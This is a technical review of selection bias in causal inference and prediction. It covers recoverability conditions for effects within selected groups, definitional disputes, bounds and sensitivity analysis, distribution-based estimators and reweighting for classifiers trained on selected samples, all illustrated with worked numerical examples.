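Weighting can also leave an estimate almost unchanged. *Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Sample Selection Bias* studies patients referred to Johns Hopkins Hospital for a liver transplant in 2016 and 2017. Patients have to complete a long series of tests and appointments before a committee decides whether to put them on the waiting list. Of the 593 patients, 174 did not finish. Compared with those who finished, they came from slightly more deprived neighbourhoods, and fewer of them were white (55 per cent against 67 per cent).

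The researchers studied how private insurance, their stand-in for socioeconomic position, affects the chance of being listed. They separated the part of the effect that runs through a social worker's assessment from the rest. They estimated selection weights of the 2018 form from age, sex, race and neighbourhood deprivation, which the hospital had recorded for everyone it considered.

| Effect of private insurance on listing (risk ratio) | Unweighted | Weighted |
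|---|---|---|
| Through the social worker's assessment | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| Through all other routes | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Total | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The paper concludes that selection had little influence on these results. The weights could not change them much. About 71 per cent of all patients finished the evaluation, including 75 per cent of white patients, 66 per cent of black patients and 60 per cent of the others, so with weights based on race alone, each patient in these groups would count as 0.95, 1.06 and 1.17 patients respectively. In the paper's simulation, by contrast, selection depends strongly on a variable that also changes the size of the direct effect. At the strongest setting, the unweighted estimate of a direct effect of 0.5 would be about 1.7, while the weighted estimates stayed correct.

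The hospital result therefore rules out a large bias from the four recorded characteristics, but not from other causes of dropping out. The paper mentions financial hardship, unstable housing and trouble getting to appointments as possible reasons. Social workers also consider housing and transport in the assessments that affect who is listed. If these factors influence both dropout and listing, they connect selection to the outcome along a path that none of the recorded variables blocks, and weights based on those variables cannot remove the resulting bias.

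## Causal effects within the selected group, 2020 to 2026

Many researchers want to know a treatment's effect only for the people in their data. A drug company wants to know how well a cancer drug works for diagnosed patients, and a firm wants to know whether flexible hours reduce sick days among its own staff. The data already describe the group of interest, so estimating this effect seems easier than recovering the effect for the whole population. Qiu and colleagues treat the task as an ordinary causal inference problem, with the selected group as the population. That works if treatment is unconfounded within the group, but selection can create confounding there.

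In *s-ID* (2023; AAAI 2024), Abouei, Mokhtarian and Kiyavash asked when P(y | do(x), S=1) can be recovered from P(v | S=1).

### The two-part condition

For one treatment and one outcome, with every common cause measured, the effect within the selected group is recoverable if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. X is not an ancestor of S, so treatment does not affect selection.
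2. S d-separates X from Y in the graph without the arrows out of X.

If the second condition holds, the comparison in the sample is already correct:

P(y | do(x), S=1) = P(y | x, S=1).

Otherwise, if the first condition holds, the analyst adjusts for the direct causes of treatment, with weights from the sample:

P(y | do(x), S=1) = Σ_pa P(y | x, pa, S=1) P(pa | S=1).

(If the outcome is itself a direct cause of treatment, treatment cannot affect it, and the answer is P(y | S=1).)

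The adjustment works because people with the same values of the direct causes of treatment differ in treatment only by chance. If treatment does not affect selection, selection cannot link this chance variation to anything else. But if treatment affects selection, the chance variation becomes linked to the other causes of selection, as with Berkson's inpatients, and these may also affect the outcome. The theorem shows that when treatment affects selection, no formula gives the correct effect unless the raw comparison in the sample already does.

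Measuring all common causes is enough to identify every effect from a random sample, but not from a selected group, even when the effects of interest are those within that group.

Abouei and colleagues also cover several treatments at once. The joint effect of treatments that do not affect selection is always recoverable. It equals the distribution of all ancestors of S in the sample, multiplied by P(v_i | pa_i, S=1) for each remaining variable except the treatments. If some treatments do affect selection, a single d-separation test is enough to determine whether their joint effect is recoverable. The algorithm is sound and complete, and its running time is proportional to the number of variables and arrows.

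### Smoking bans in selected countries

The units in the main example are countries. X is a ban on smoking in public places, Z is the smoking rate, Y is the lung cancer rate and W is the average age. The arrows are X → Z → Y, W → Y and W → X, the last because countries with older populations may worry more about health and pass more bans.

Suppose that half of all countries are old, and that 80 per cent of old countries and 20 per cent of young ones have a ban. Smoking is common in 20 per cent of countries with a ban and 80 per cent of those without. Among old countries, lung cancer is common in 90 per cent of those where smoking is common and 10 per cent of the rest. Among young countries, lung cancer is common in 10 per cent whether or not smoking is common. A ban then lowers the chance that lung cancer is common by 48 points in old countries and does not change it in young ones, so the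 average reduction is 24 points.

Suppose the data include 80 per cent of young countries and 20 per cent of old ones. A ban does not change a country's age structure, so the first condition holds. Adjusting for age within the sample gives 0.2 × 48, or about 10 points, which is the correct effect for these countries. The worldwide figure of 24 points cannot be recovered from the same data, because age affects both cancer and selection.

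If the data instead include 80 per cent of countries with many smokers and 20 per cent of the others, a ban affects selection through the smoking rate. The path X ← W → Y also stays open, so both conditions fail. The correct value of the target is 18 points, but a program that adjusted for age and ignored selection would give 14. Old countries have more bans and therefore fewer smokers, so they make up only 39 per cent of the sample. If all countries had a ban, or none did, old and young countries would be equally likely to enter the sample. No formula can recover the correct value from the selected data alone.

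### Which people are "the selected"?

The 18-point figure compares two different sets of countries, those that would enter the data if every country had a ban and those that would enter if none did. This is because P(y | do(x), S=1) describes outcomes among the countries selected after the treatment is set. Mathur and Shpitser call such a comparison the net treatment difference. It is a causal effect on a fixed group only if treatment does not affect selection.

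Abouei and colleagues point out that X can have an "effect" on Y within the selected group even if it has none in the population. In the first section's example, the operation changes nobody's genes, but the share of people with the genetic variant among those who die may still depend on whether everyone or no one has the operation.

An analyst may instead want the average effect on the actual participants, which may or may not be recoverable. In the graph X → Y → S, suppose again that training raises the chance of high earnings from 40 to 60 per cent, and that 80 per cent of high earners and 40 per cent of the others reply. The net difference is recoverable and equals the 18-point difference in the sample.

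Suppose also that a lottery enrols 20 per cent of the population. If the programme helps 20 per cent of people and harms nobody, its average effect on the people who actually reply is 17 points. If it helps 36 per cent and harms 16 per cent, the effect on them is 10 points. Both cases produce the same selected data, so the effect on the actual respondents cannot be recovered from those data. Sjölander's 2023 result, that selection on the outcome prevents identification within the selected population, therefore does not contradict the theorem in *s-ID*.

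The opposite can also happen. In the earlier example, where motivation affects enrolment and earnings and enrolled people are more likely to enter the data, adjusting within the sample gave 0.136. This is the correct average effect on the actual participants, although the population effect is 0.10. The net difference is also 0.10, because everyone would have the same chance of entry if all or none enrolled, but it cannot be recovered from the sample.

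Schnell and Kenah (2024), in *Graphical tools for detection and control of selection bias*, explain when the effect on actual participants is still meaningful even though the treatment affects selection. They imagine splitting the treatment into a component that affects the outcome and another that affects selection. For example, enrolment might teach skills and also put people on the survey's mailing list. The analyst can then ask what the skills do for a fixed group of respondents. This split is impossible when the treatment affects selection through the outcome (X → Y → S), because the skills themselves change who replies.

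### Hidden common causes

*Causal Effect Identification in a Sub-Population with Latent Variables* (Abouei, Mokhtarian and colleagues, 2024) extended the problem to unmeasured common causes. In its example, X is a cholesterol drug, Y is heart disease and Z is diet and exercise. Income affects both X and Z. The study covers a region whose inhabitants have particular diets and a higher genetic risk, so Z affects S, and genes affect both S and Y. The graph has no arrow from diet to heart disease, which is unrealistic but keeps the example simple.

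In the whole population, P(y | x) is the causal effect. Within the region it is not, because S is a collider on the path X ↔ Z → S ↔ Y. The correct formula adjusts for diet:

P(y | do(x), S=1) = Σ_z P(y | x, z, S=1) P(z | S=1).

Suppose that half of the population eats well, and that 80 per cent of them and 20 per cent of the others take the drug. Half of the population has the genetic risk, independently of diet and drug use. People enter the data with probability 0.2 if they eat well and lack the genetic risk, and with probability 0.8 otherwise. Without the drug, 60 per cent of people with the genetic risk and 20 per cent of the others fall ill, and the drug lowers both figures by 5 percentage points. In the sample, drug users fall ill 2 points more often than non-users. Adjusting for diet gives the correct reduction of 5 points.

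The algorithm resembles the subroutine IDENTIFY from the previous sections, but it works with larger groups of linked variables. Two variables can belong to the same group even if the chain of two-headed arrows between them runs through variables that affect selection, because conditioning on S = 1 opens such chains. Abouei and colleagues proved that the algorithm is sound but only conjectured that it is complete, so an effect may still be recoverable when the algorithm fails.

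They also proved that the effect in the whole population, P(y | do(x)), is recoverable from selected data alone if and only if the effect within the selected group is recoverable and Y is independent of S once an experimenter sets X. The two effects are then equal. With only selected data, recovering the effect within the selected group is therefore never harder than recovering the effect in the whole population, although it can be harder than the ordinary problem with a random sample.

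### Folding selection into two-headed arrows

All of these results require a graph that shows what affects selection. Analysts often do not know what affects it, or do not realise that any selection took place. Spirtes and colleagues noted in 1995 that the selected group may have a different causal graph from the population. Chen, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection*, show how to construct a model of the selected group that no longer contains S.

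Their example is a mechanic who sees only cars that have failed to start. A car starts only if its battery is charged and its starter motor works. Suppose that 10 per cent of all cars have a flat battery and, independently, 5 per cent have a broken starter. Among the cars in the garage, 66 per cent have only a flat battery, 31 per cent have only a broken starter and 3 per cent have both. Charging the battery will therefore start 66 per cent of them. A model of all cars, in which the two faults are independent, predicts 95 per cent.

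The construction has three steps:

1. Merge the background factors that determine selection into a single factor.
2. Replace its distribution with the distribution among the selected units.
3. Remove the unobserved variables, including S.

In the mechanic's model, this puts a two-headed arrow between battery and starter. The arrow can therefore represent a hidden common cause, hidden selection or both. Pearl recommended this interpretation in his textbook, and Chen and colleagues provide the mathematics for it.

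The new model gives correct distributions for the selected group, both without intervention and after interventions on variables that do not affect selection, and correct answers to counterfactual questions about those variables. It is linear if the original model was linear, and has no loops if the original had none. The analyst can apply the usual rules for adjustment, the do-calculus and instrumental variables to it as if there had been no selection.

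The model can't be interpreted the same way for interventions on ancestors of S, because they can change which cars are selected. If the mechanic asks what would have happened had the owners charged their batteries the night before, the answer concerns a different set of cars, because many would never have reached the garage.

Merging factors also discards information. In the cholesterol example, income and genes would become one factor that affects both the drug and heart disease. This would add the arrow X ↔ Y and make the effect look unrecoverable, although adjusting for diet recovers it. The method is most useful when the analyst knows too little about selection to draw S.

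### The dispute over the term

Epidemiologists disagree about whether an unrepresentative sample is enough for selection bias, or whether selection must also create a spurious association between treatment and outcome. The first section's fitness survey has a graph on which their definitions disagree:

centres → health ← income → S.

As before, the gain is 0.07 among respondents and 0.15 in the whole country.

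| Approach | Selection bias in the fitness survey? |
|---|---|
| Hernán and colleagues (2004) | No, because selection is not a common effect of the centres and health, or of their causes |
| Lu and colleagues (2022) | Yes, but only "type 2", of −0.08 |
| Kenah | Yes, unless the analyst adjusts for income |
| Mathur and Shpitser | No "internal bias", but a "net-external bias" of −0.08 |

One argument for the narrow definition is that a collider can make a useless treatment look effective, even for the participants themselves, whereas the fitness survey would show no effect if the centres had no effect on anyone. On this view, 0.07 is correct for the respondents, and the mistake is applying it to the whole country.

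Kenah objects that the narrow definition covers only bias that can arise when treatment has no effect. The traditional definition is a difference in some measure of association between participants and the eligible population, and its weakness is that a study can count as biased on one measure and unbiased on another. Suppose the centres raised the chance of good health by 0.15 in both income groups, from 0.6 for well-off people and from 0.2 for the others. The survey would show the correct difference of 0.15, but a risk ratio of 1.27 instead of 1.38. Kenah therefore counts a study as having selection bias whenever the cohort and case-control conditions both fail, whatever measure the researchers report.

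This definition is very broad. Under it, a randomised trial of volunteers has selection bias even if the treatment does nothing, as long as some unadjusted factor affects both volunteering and the disease. The trial's estimate of no effect would be correct, but the risk in each arm would differ from the risk in the eligible population.

Kenah also doubts Greenland's classic 1977 example of bias without a collider. The risk ratio was 1.69 in the full cohort and 2.05 among those who remained in the study, although dropping out seemed unrelated to exposure. But the people who left and those who stayed did not differ significantly in risk (p = 0.49). Multiplying all the counts by 100 makes that difference in risk significant, but it also makes an association between exposure and dropping out significant, which would make selection a collider.

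*Toward a clearer definition of selection bias when estimating causal effects* (Lu, Cole and colleagues, 2022) keeps both meanings of selection bias but separates them. Type 1 bias is the difference between the estimate and the true effect in the sample, and type 2 bias is the difference between the true effects in the sample and in the target population. Other papers also use the term broadly. *Bounding Bias Due to Selection* (2018) notes that the bias can occur whether or not the selected group is the target population, and *Investigations of sharp bounds for causal effects under selection bias* (Zetterstrom, Sjölander and Waernbaum, 2025) describes it as a possible threat to both internal and external validity.

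Mathur and Shpitser accept the separation but criticise Lu and colleagues' graphical rule for type 1 bias, which is to look for a collider that opens a backdoor path. The graph X → Y → S shows no collider or backdoor path, yet the sample does not give the effect on the participants. The rule works here only if the analyst adds the background factor of Y to the graph, as in the "virtual collider" of Bareinboim and colleagues.

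They replace it with two tests on the graph of a world in which an experimenter sets the treatment. Let Y(x) and S(x) be the outcome and the selection status a person would have under treatment x, and let Z be covariates that the treatment does not affect:

1. Y(x) is independent of the treatment the person would otherwise have taken, given S(x) and Z.
2. Y(x) is independent of S(x), given Z.

If the first test succeeds, the sample comparison within each level of Z equals the net difference. If, in addition, treatment does not affect selection, this comparison also equals the effect on the actual participants. If the second test succeeds, the net difference equals the population effect. The fitness survey passes the first test without any covariates but passes the second only after conditioning on income.

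The two tests can call for different covariates. Mathur and Shpitser consider a study of COVID-19 vaccination among people who chose to get tested. Caution affects both vaccination and testing, and contact with someone who has symptoms affects both testing and infection. Adjusting for caution is enough to estimate the effect among tested people, but estimating the population effect requires adjusting for contact. In an actual study of 583 visitors to a testing clinic in India and 55 hospital patients, full vaccination was associated with much lower odds of infection (odds ratio 0.17), and adjusting for age and other illnesses barely changed this. If contact with symptomatic people also influenced who came to the clinic, the odds ratio could be wrong for both tested people and the population.

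## What stronger assumptions and bounds add when recovery fails, 2015 to 2026

If an effect is not recoverable, the graph and the selected data are consistent with more than one value. Hünermund and Bareinboim illustrate this with a model of women's employment and wages, where an analyst cannot control for selection without stronger assumptions about the form of the relationships. But she can report the range of effects that fit the data, or rule out some values by making assumptions beyond those in the graph.

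### Worst-case bounds

Suppose 60 per cent of treated people enter the data, and 80 per cent of those have the outcome. Then 48 per cent of all treated people are in the data and have the outcome. Nobody knows the outcomes of the missing 40 per cent. If none of them has the outcome, the rate among all treated people is 48 per cent, and if all do, it is 88 per cent.

The width of this range equals the share of people missing from the sample, so a larger sample doesn't narrow it if the participation rate stays the same. Only 5.5 per cent of the people UK Biobank invited took part, so the range for any rate among everyone invited would be 94.5 percentage points wide.

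To bound a causal effect, the analyst repeats the calculation for untreated people. If 60 per cent of them enter the sample and half of those have the outcome, the outcome rate among all untreated people is between 0.30 and 0.70. Without confounding, the effect is between 0.48 − 0.70 = −0.22 and 0.88 − 0.30 = 0.58. When 60 per cent of each group enters, this range excludes zero only if the rates in the sample differ by more than about 67 percentage points. If less than half of each group enters, the range always includes zero.

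In the two worlds of the first section, a coin toss decides treatment, and 80 per cent of treated units and 50 per cent of untreated units enter the sample. The bounds on the effect are −0.5 and 0.2, and the true effects in the two worlds, 0 and −0.3, both lie between them.

These calculations use outside knowledge of the share of each treatment group that entered the sample. If the analyst knows only that 60 per cent of the whole population entered, and half of the sample is treated, the missing people could all be treated, so the range for the treated rate widens from 0.48–0.88 to 0.34–0.91.

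Zetterstrom and Waernbaum (2023), in *SelectionBias*, present software that computes worst-case bounds from the selected data and the overall share of people who entered the sample. They warn that the bounds on a risk ratio can be practically useless for rare outcomes. For example, if 60 per cent of each group enters the sample and 1 per cent of those have the outcome, each group's risk is between 0.6 and 40.6 per cent, and the risk ratio could be anywhere from about 1/68 to 68.

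The software can also use limits on the risk among the missing people. If the analyst assumes that between 30 and 90 per cent of the missing treated people have the outcome, the range in the first example shrinks to 0.60–0.84. The selected data cannot support such limits, but a follow-up survey of some non-respondents could.

### How strong would selection have to be?

Louisa Smith and Tyler VanderWeele take a different approach in *Bounding Bias Due to Selection*. They assume that the measured covariates remove confounding, and that some unmeasured factor U, together with treatment, would separate the outcome from selection. The analyst then states how strongly U could be related to the outcome and to selection, using four numbers:

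- R₁ is the highest risk of the outcome at any value of U, divided by the lowest, among treated people.
- R₀ is the same ratio among untreated people.
- Q₁ is the largest factor by which any value of U is more common inside the data than outside, among treated people.
- Q₀ is the largest factor by which any value of U is more common outside the data than inside, among untreated people.

The risk ratio in the sample can then exceed the true one by at most the bounding factor

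R₁Q₁/(R₁ + Q₁ − 1) × R₀Q₀/(R₀ + Q₀ − 1).

Q₁ and Q₀ are defined in opposite directions because the overestimate is largest when the sample overrepresents high-risk people among the treated and underrepresents them among the untreated. If U is unrelated to the outcome or to selection, the factor is 1 and there is no bias.

Their main example is a study in north-east Brazil of the Zika virus and microcephaly, a birth defect in which the baby's head is too small. The odds ratio was 73.1, which is close to the risk ratio because the defect is rare. The study included live births and stillbirths but missed pregnancies that ended in miscarriage or abortion. Access to medical care might affect both the risk of microcephaly and whether a pregnancy ends early. Suppose access to care changes the risk of microcephaly by a factor of up to 2, Q₁ is 1.7 and Q₀ is 1.5. The bounding factor is then (3.4/2.7)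 × (3/2.5) = 1.51, so the true odds ratio is at least 73.1/1.51 = 48.4.

A reader who distrusts these numbers can ask how large they would have to be to explain the whole association. If all four are equal and the risk ratio in the sample is RR, each must be at least

√RR + √(RR − √RR).

For selection bias alone to explain the Zika association, four equal bias parameters would each have to be at least 16.6, or 6.7 to explain the lower end of the confidence interval, 13.0. Few social factors are that strongly related to anything, so selection is an unlikely explanation. Most associations in epidemiology are much weaker, and for a risk ratio of 1.5, four parameters of 1.75 are enough.

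The four numbers cannot be estimated from the sample, because U is unmeasured and two of the numbers describe people outside the data. The factor can also be larger than any possible bias. According to Zetterstrom and Waernbaum, bounds from 2025 combine the same four numbers with the data and are generally as tight as possible, though some also require the selection probability.

### Using a known independence

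Bounds leave a range, but an extra assumption can sometimes single out one answer. Evans and Didelez (2015), in *Recovering from Selection Bias using Marginal Structure in Discrete Models*, consider a case-control study, which on its own gives the odds ratio but not the risks. Suppose that researchers also know that a genetic variant and an environmental exposure are independent in the population. With the paper's numbers, the study might find:

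| Person has | Patients | Others | Mix of 25% patients and 75% others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant and exposure | 40% | 20% | 25% |
| Variant only | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| Exposure only | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| Neither | 40% | 20% | 25% |

The variant and the exposure are positively associated among patients and negatively among everyone else. Only a mix with 25 per cent patients makes them independent, so a quarter of the population must have the disease. Bayes' rule then gives a risk of 40 per cent for people with both or neither, and 10 per cent for people with only one.

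These risks are still not recoverable under the 2014 theorem, which requires a formula that works in every population that fits the graph. Evans and Didelez allow the formula to fail in some populations, provided these arise only through an exact numerical coincidence or an additional independence. For example, if the variant is unrelated to the disease and the exposure, it is independent of the exposure in any mix of patients and controls, so the study does not determine the share of patients in the population. The estimate is unstable in populations close to these exceptions. The method also adds little when the disease is rare, because the controls then already resemble the population.

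The data can sometimes refute the assumed independence. If the association has the same sign among patients and others, there may be no mix of the two groups that removes it, which would refute the assumption, or there may be two. But with two yes/no variables, the analyst has one equation for one unknown, so a false assumption can go undetected and give the wrong share of patients. If the variant has three forms, there are two equations, and the analyst can use one to find the share and the other to check the assumption.

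### Assuming additive noise

For continuous variables, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *On the Identifiability and Estimation of Functional Causal Models*, assume that Y = f(X) + E, where the noise E is independent of X. They also assume that selection depends only on Y, though it can depend on Y in any way. Unlike Heckman's correction, their method needs no records of the people who were not selected.

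They prove that if the noise does not follow a normal distribution, the data determine f up to a constant. The analyst can therefore recover how much Y changes when X changes, but not the average level of Y. This is because she can always multiply the selection probability by a factor exp(cy) without changing the distribution of the observed data. Since y = f(x) + e, the factor splits into one part that depends on x and one that depends on the noise, and different distributions of X and E can cancel both. If she also knows that the noise is symmetric around zero, the data determine the level too.

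With normal noise, even the size of the effect is undetermined. Suppose each unit of X raises Y by 2, the noise has variance 1, and a unit enters the sample with probability e^(−y²/2), so extreme outcomes are rare in the data. In the sample, each unit of X raises Y by only 1, and the noise has variance 1/2. A random sample from a population with an effect of 1 and noise variance 1/2 can look exactly the same.

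Zhang and colleagues tested two estimators on simulated data with non-normal noise. Both usually came closer to the true function f than ordinary regression did, though both sometimes got stuck in a poor solution. The researchers also fitted the model to data on the age and strength of concrete and found that very strong samples seemed to be missing, but they had no independent record of excluded samples to check this against.

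### Families of distributions

Qiu and colleagues extended this approach to selection that depends on treatment, outcome and covariates at the same time. Instead of drawing a graph, the analyst specifies a family of possible distributions for each of three things: the probability of treatment given the covariates Z, the joint distribution of Z and the outcome under each treatment, and the probability of selection. Write Y(x) for the outcome a person would have under treatment x. If there is no unmeasured confounding,

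P(x, y, z | S=1) = P(S=1 | x, y, z)/P(S=1) · P(x | z) · P(Z=z, Y(x)=y).

Their condition requires that any two combinations from these families with different average effects also give different values of this product somewhere. They prove that the average effect is recoverable if and only if the condition holds. The condition is close to the definition of recoverability, with families of distributions in place of a graph. The results on which families satisfy it are more informative.

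A hard cut-off excludes some units completely and admits all others. The condition then holds if the logarithm of each density is a polynomial, as it is for the normal distribution, and some units from both treatment groups remain. Suppose that only people with Y above 0 enter, and that the density of Y in the sample at 0, 1 and 2 is in the proportions 1 : 0.607 : 0.135. The logarithms are 0, −0.5 and −2. If the analyst assumes that Y is normally distributed in the population, these points must lie on a parabola. The only one that fits is −y²/2, which peaks at 0, so she concludes that the population average is 0, although the sample average is 0.80. Without that assumption, she could not rule out a population where nobody is below 0.

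**Probabilistic selection.** Here every kind of unit enters the sample with a probability above some minimum d. According to Qiu and colleagues, the condition then holds for normal, Laplace, Pareto and log-normal outcomes. Selection can change the ratio of two densities only by a limited factor, but the ratio of two normal densities with different averages grows without limit in the tails, so no permitted selection can make the two populations look the same.

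This does not contradict the result for normal noise, because e^(−y²/2) has no minimum above zero. But assuming a minimum selection probability adds very little information in practice. Compare X = 0 with X = 1 in that example, and suppose that at least 1 per cent of every kind of unit enters the sample. A population with an effect of 1 can produce practically the same sample as one with an effect of 2 for all outcomes below 4.3, if its own selection probabilities vary between 1 and 100 per cent. Only about one in 2,400 treated people in the sample has a higher outcome, so an analyst would need a huge sample to distinguish the two effects.

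The proof also has two gaps. For the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and falls off exponentially on both sides, it assumes that populations with different effects also differ in spread. If their spread is the same, the ratio of their densities is bounded and selection can hide the difference. Suppose treated outcomes have an average of 0 and a scale of 1, and the chance of entering the sample is 13.5 per cent for outcomes below 0, e^(2y−2) for outcomes y between 0 and 1, and 100 per cent for outcomes above 1. The treated people in the sample then look like a random sample from a Laplace distribution with an average of 1. If untreated outcomes average 0 and selection does not distort them, the data fit both an effect of 0 and an effect of 1.

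The proof also holds the covariate distribution fixed, which amounts to knowing it. In the fitness survey from the first section, the effect is 0.15 when half of the country is well off. A random sample from a country where 90 per cent are well off would produce the same data, but the effect there is 0.07. A normally distributed health score would not help, since the two countries differ only in income. As with the adjustment formulas, the analyst needs external data on income or an assumption about its distribution.

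### The estimators and their tests

Both of Qiu and colleagues' estimators build on those of Zhang and colleagues. The analyst proceeds in three steps:

1. She estimates each unit's probability of treatment and keeps the range of covariates where both treatments occur.
2. She fits a model of the outcome together with a selection function β. She can do this by maximum likelihood, or by score matching, which fits the slope of the log density and so avoids computing its total area.
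3. She weights each unit by 1/β to estimate the population's covariate distribution, and averages the predicted effects over it.

Different selection functions can fit the data almost equally well, so the second step includes a penalty that favours weak selection. In the example with normal noise, the penalty would favour an effect of 1 and random sampling, even if the true effect is 2.

In the main simulations, each data set had 5,000 units, of which about 3,000 remained after selection. Untreated units with extreme covariate values never entered, and all other units entered with a probability that rose with the outcome. Over five runs per setting, the corrected estimators were generally closer to the truth than methods that ignore selection on the outcome, but they varied more. The result for probabilistic selection does not cover these simulations, because their selection probability has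 no minimum above zero. For example, treated units with the lowest covariate values have an average outcome of −3.6, at which the chance of entry is less than one in a million.

Further simulations show how unstable the estimators can be. The table gives the average error, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Method | Outcome follows a sine curve | Outcome follows a logarithm | Steep selection on the outcome |
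|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting for treatment only | 3.62 (0.08) | 4.34 (0.07) | 4.21 (0.07) |
| Polynomial regression | 3.66 (0.15) | −2.58 (0.39) | −1.35 (0.18) |
| Maximum likelihood, uncorrected | 2.04 (0.11) | −3.71 (0.32) | −1.98 (0.42) |
| Maximum likelihood, corrected | 3.63 (1.76) | 1.66 (3.24) | −1.76 (0.76) |
| Score matching, uncorrected | 2.87 (1.11) | −1.65 (0.84) | −2.90 (3.45) |
| Score matching, corrected | 1.28 (1.49) | 0.31 (3.47) | −1.10 (0.33) |

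Corrected score matching has the smallest average error in all three columns. But with an average error of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 3.47, an estimate from a single data set can easily be wrong by 3 or more. For the sine curve, correcting the maximum likelihood estimator made it worse.

The last test used 10,000 people from All of Us, a large American health database. The data on body mass index and type 2 diabetes diagnoses were real, but the researchers simulated the outcome and the selection, which left about 2,500 people. The corrected estimators reduced the bias but did not remove it. Qiu and colleagues suspect that weak overlap caused the remaining bias, since some people had only about a 5 per cent probability of having diabetes. The researchers chose an outcome that satisfies their assumptions about distributions, so the test does not show whether real outcomes satisfy them.

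### Are the assumptions weaker, and can anyone check them?

Qiu and colleagues describe their conditions as strictly weaker than those of earlier work. They are weaker in one respect, since the analyst does not need to know which observed variables affect selection. With arrows X → Y, X → S and Y → S, no graphical method can recover the effect of X on Y, but adding an assumption about distributions sometimes makes recovery possible.

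In other respects the graphical theorems are stronger. They hold for any distribution, and RC can recover some effects despite hidden common causes, as in the example about contacts and the job centre. Qiu and colleagues rule out unmeasured confounding, and their proofs that the graphical criteria are special cases cover only graphs with a treatment, an outcome, observed covariates and S. The comparison with Zhang and colleagues is also mixed. They allow selection on the outcome to take any form and do not specify a family for the noise distribution, but they do not allow selection on treatment or covariates.

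Qiu and colleagues also write that their assumptions about distributions, unlike a causal graph, "can be empirically tested", but selected data allow only a partial test. With a hard cut-off, the analyst can check whether the visible part of the density has the assumed shape, but not whether the missing part does. The check is much weaker with probabilistic selection. If the minimum selection probability is 10 per cent, selection can shrink one part of a normal curve tenfold relative to another, so only extreme departures from the normal shape would refute the assumption.

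Analysts cannot confirm the minimum from the sample either, because it does not count the people who stayed out. An overall response rate gives only the average probability of entry. No amount of data on the measured variables, whether from selected or unselected people, can rule out unmeasured confounding. To test the assumed family beyond the visible part, analysts need outcomes from people who did not enter, for example from a follow-up of non-respondents.

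## Training predictors on selected samples, 2004 to 2026

Banks deciding on loans and hospitals looking for high-risk patients often need a prediction rather than a causal effect. A predictor is trained to estimate P(y | x), the probability of a label Y, such as default or disease, given features X. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, gives the example of a model that predicts a treatment's side effects. The model can learn only from patients whom doctors chose to treat, and doctors do not choose them at random.

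Bareinboim and colleagues point out that P(y | x) in their 2014 theorem can be a predictor of a label y from features x. Selected data therefore give the correct P(y | x) for every population that fits the causal graph if and only if the features d-separate the label from selection.

### Selection on features, labels and omitted variables

| What selection depends on | Graph | Is the sample's P(y given x) correct? |
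|---|---|---|
| Features | Y ← X → S | Yes |
| The label | X → Y → S | No |
| An omitted variable | X → Y ← W → S | No |

When selection depends on the label, the predictions are all wrong in the same direction. Suppose 2 per cent of the population has a disease, but half of the people in a data set do. An ill person is then 49 times as likely to be in the data as a healthy one, so the odds of disease in the data are 49 times the true odds at every value of the features. Someone with a true risk of 2 per cent gets a prediction of 50 per cent, although the model still ranks people correctly.

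An analyst who knows the true share can correct this by weighting each ill person by 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 and each healthy person by 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. According to *Weighted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020), her estimate of a classifier's error rate is off by at most twice her error in the share. If the true share is 3 per cent and she uses 2, the estimate can be wrong by up to 2 percentage points. That is a lot for a rare disease, since a model that calls everyone healthy would be wrong only 3 per cent of the time.

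Selection bias is harder to correct when selection depends on an omitted variable. Suppose an expert reports favourably on half of a group of loan applicants with the same income, and 5 per cent of that half would default, compared with 25 per cent of the others. If the bank lends to 90 per cent of the first half and 10 per cent of the second, 7 per cent of its borrowers default, whereas 15 per cent of all these applicants would. Weighting by income cannot change the 7 per cent, because all these borrowers get the same weight.

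*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) makes the same point about unobserved causes of the outcome, which weighting cannot correct for even with the true selection probabilities. It proposes modelling selection and outcome together, as Heckman did, which requires an instrument. If the bank has kept the expert's reports on all applicants, it can use repeated regression instead.

Zadrozny advised using every variable that affects selection as a feature. This does not help if the label affects selection, or if one of those variables will be unavailable when the model is in use. Extra features can also make predictions worse. In the earlier example about schooling and the job centre, the sample gives the correct overall share of high earners, but the predictions become wrong once the model uses enrolment, a collider, as a feature.

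### Reweighting the training data

Zadrozny considered selection on features the most important case in practice, and proposed to correct for it with the same kind of weight that appeared earlier for causal effects:

w(x) = P(S=1) / P(S=1 | x).

If S is independent of Y given X, and every x has some chance of entering the data, then for any predictor h and any loss function ℓ,

E[ℓ(h(x), y)] = E[w(x) · ℓ(h(x), y) | S=1].

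The left side is the average loss in the population, which nobody can observe, and the right side is a weighted average over the selected data. The two sides are equal by Bayes' rule, because the weight cancels the factor by which selection changes the share of each x. The analyst can estimate the weights without more labels if she has the features of a random sample of the population.

These estimates will contain errors. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, asked how much the errors matter for methods such as kernel ridge regression, a flexible form of regression with a penalty on complicated functions. Let h be the predictor trained with exact weights, ĥ the one trained with estimated weights, and R the average loss in the population. They proved that

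|R(h) − R(ĥ)| ≤ σ²κ²/(2λ) · d.

Here d is the sum of the absolute differences between the exact and estimated weights, with each set of weights scaled to add up to 1, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The constants σ and κ depend on the loss function and on how the method measures similarity between examples. A stronger penalty makes the predictor less sensitive to errors in the weights because it limits how much any single example can change the predictor.

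If the analyst sorts people into groups and estimates each group's chance of entering the sample by counting, then with high probability d is at most proportional to B²/√n₀, apart from a logarithmic factor. B is the largest inverse selection probability, and n₀ is the number of people from the rarest group in the population data. If the group least likely to enter does so with probability 1/50 instead of 1/2, B² rises from 4 to 2,500. This is only an upper limit on the damage, but it shows how sensitive weighting is to groups that rarely enter the sample.

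Cortes and colleagues tested weighting on selected samples drawn from nine public data sets. Weights estimated by counting within groups reduced the error on all nine. On one set of bank data, the error fell from 0.90 to 0.64 of the label's variance, close to the 0.61 achieved with exact weights. The gain was much smaller on most of the others. Kernel mean matching, which chooses weights so that the sample's average features match the population's, did worse than no weights on four of the nine. The test favoured weighting because the researchers tried ten selection rules on each data set and kept the one where exact weights made the most difference.

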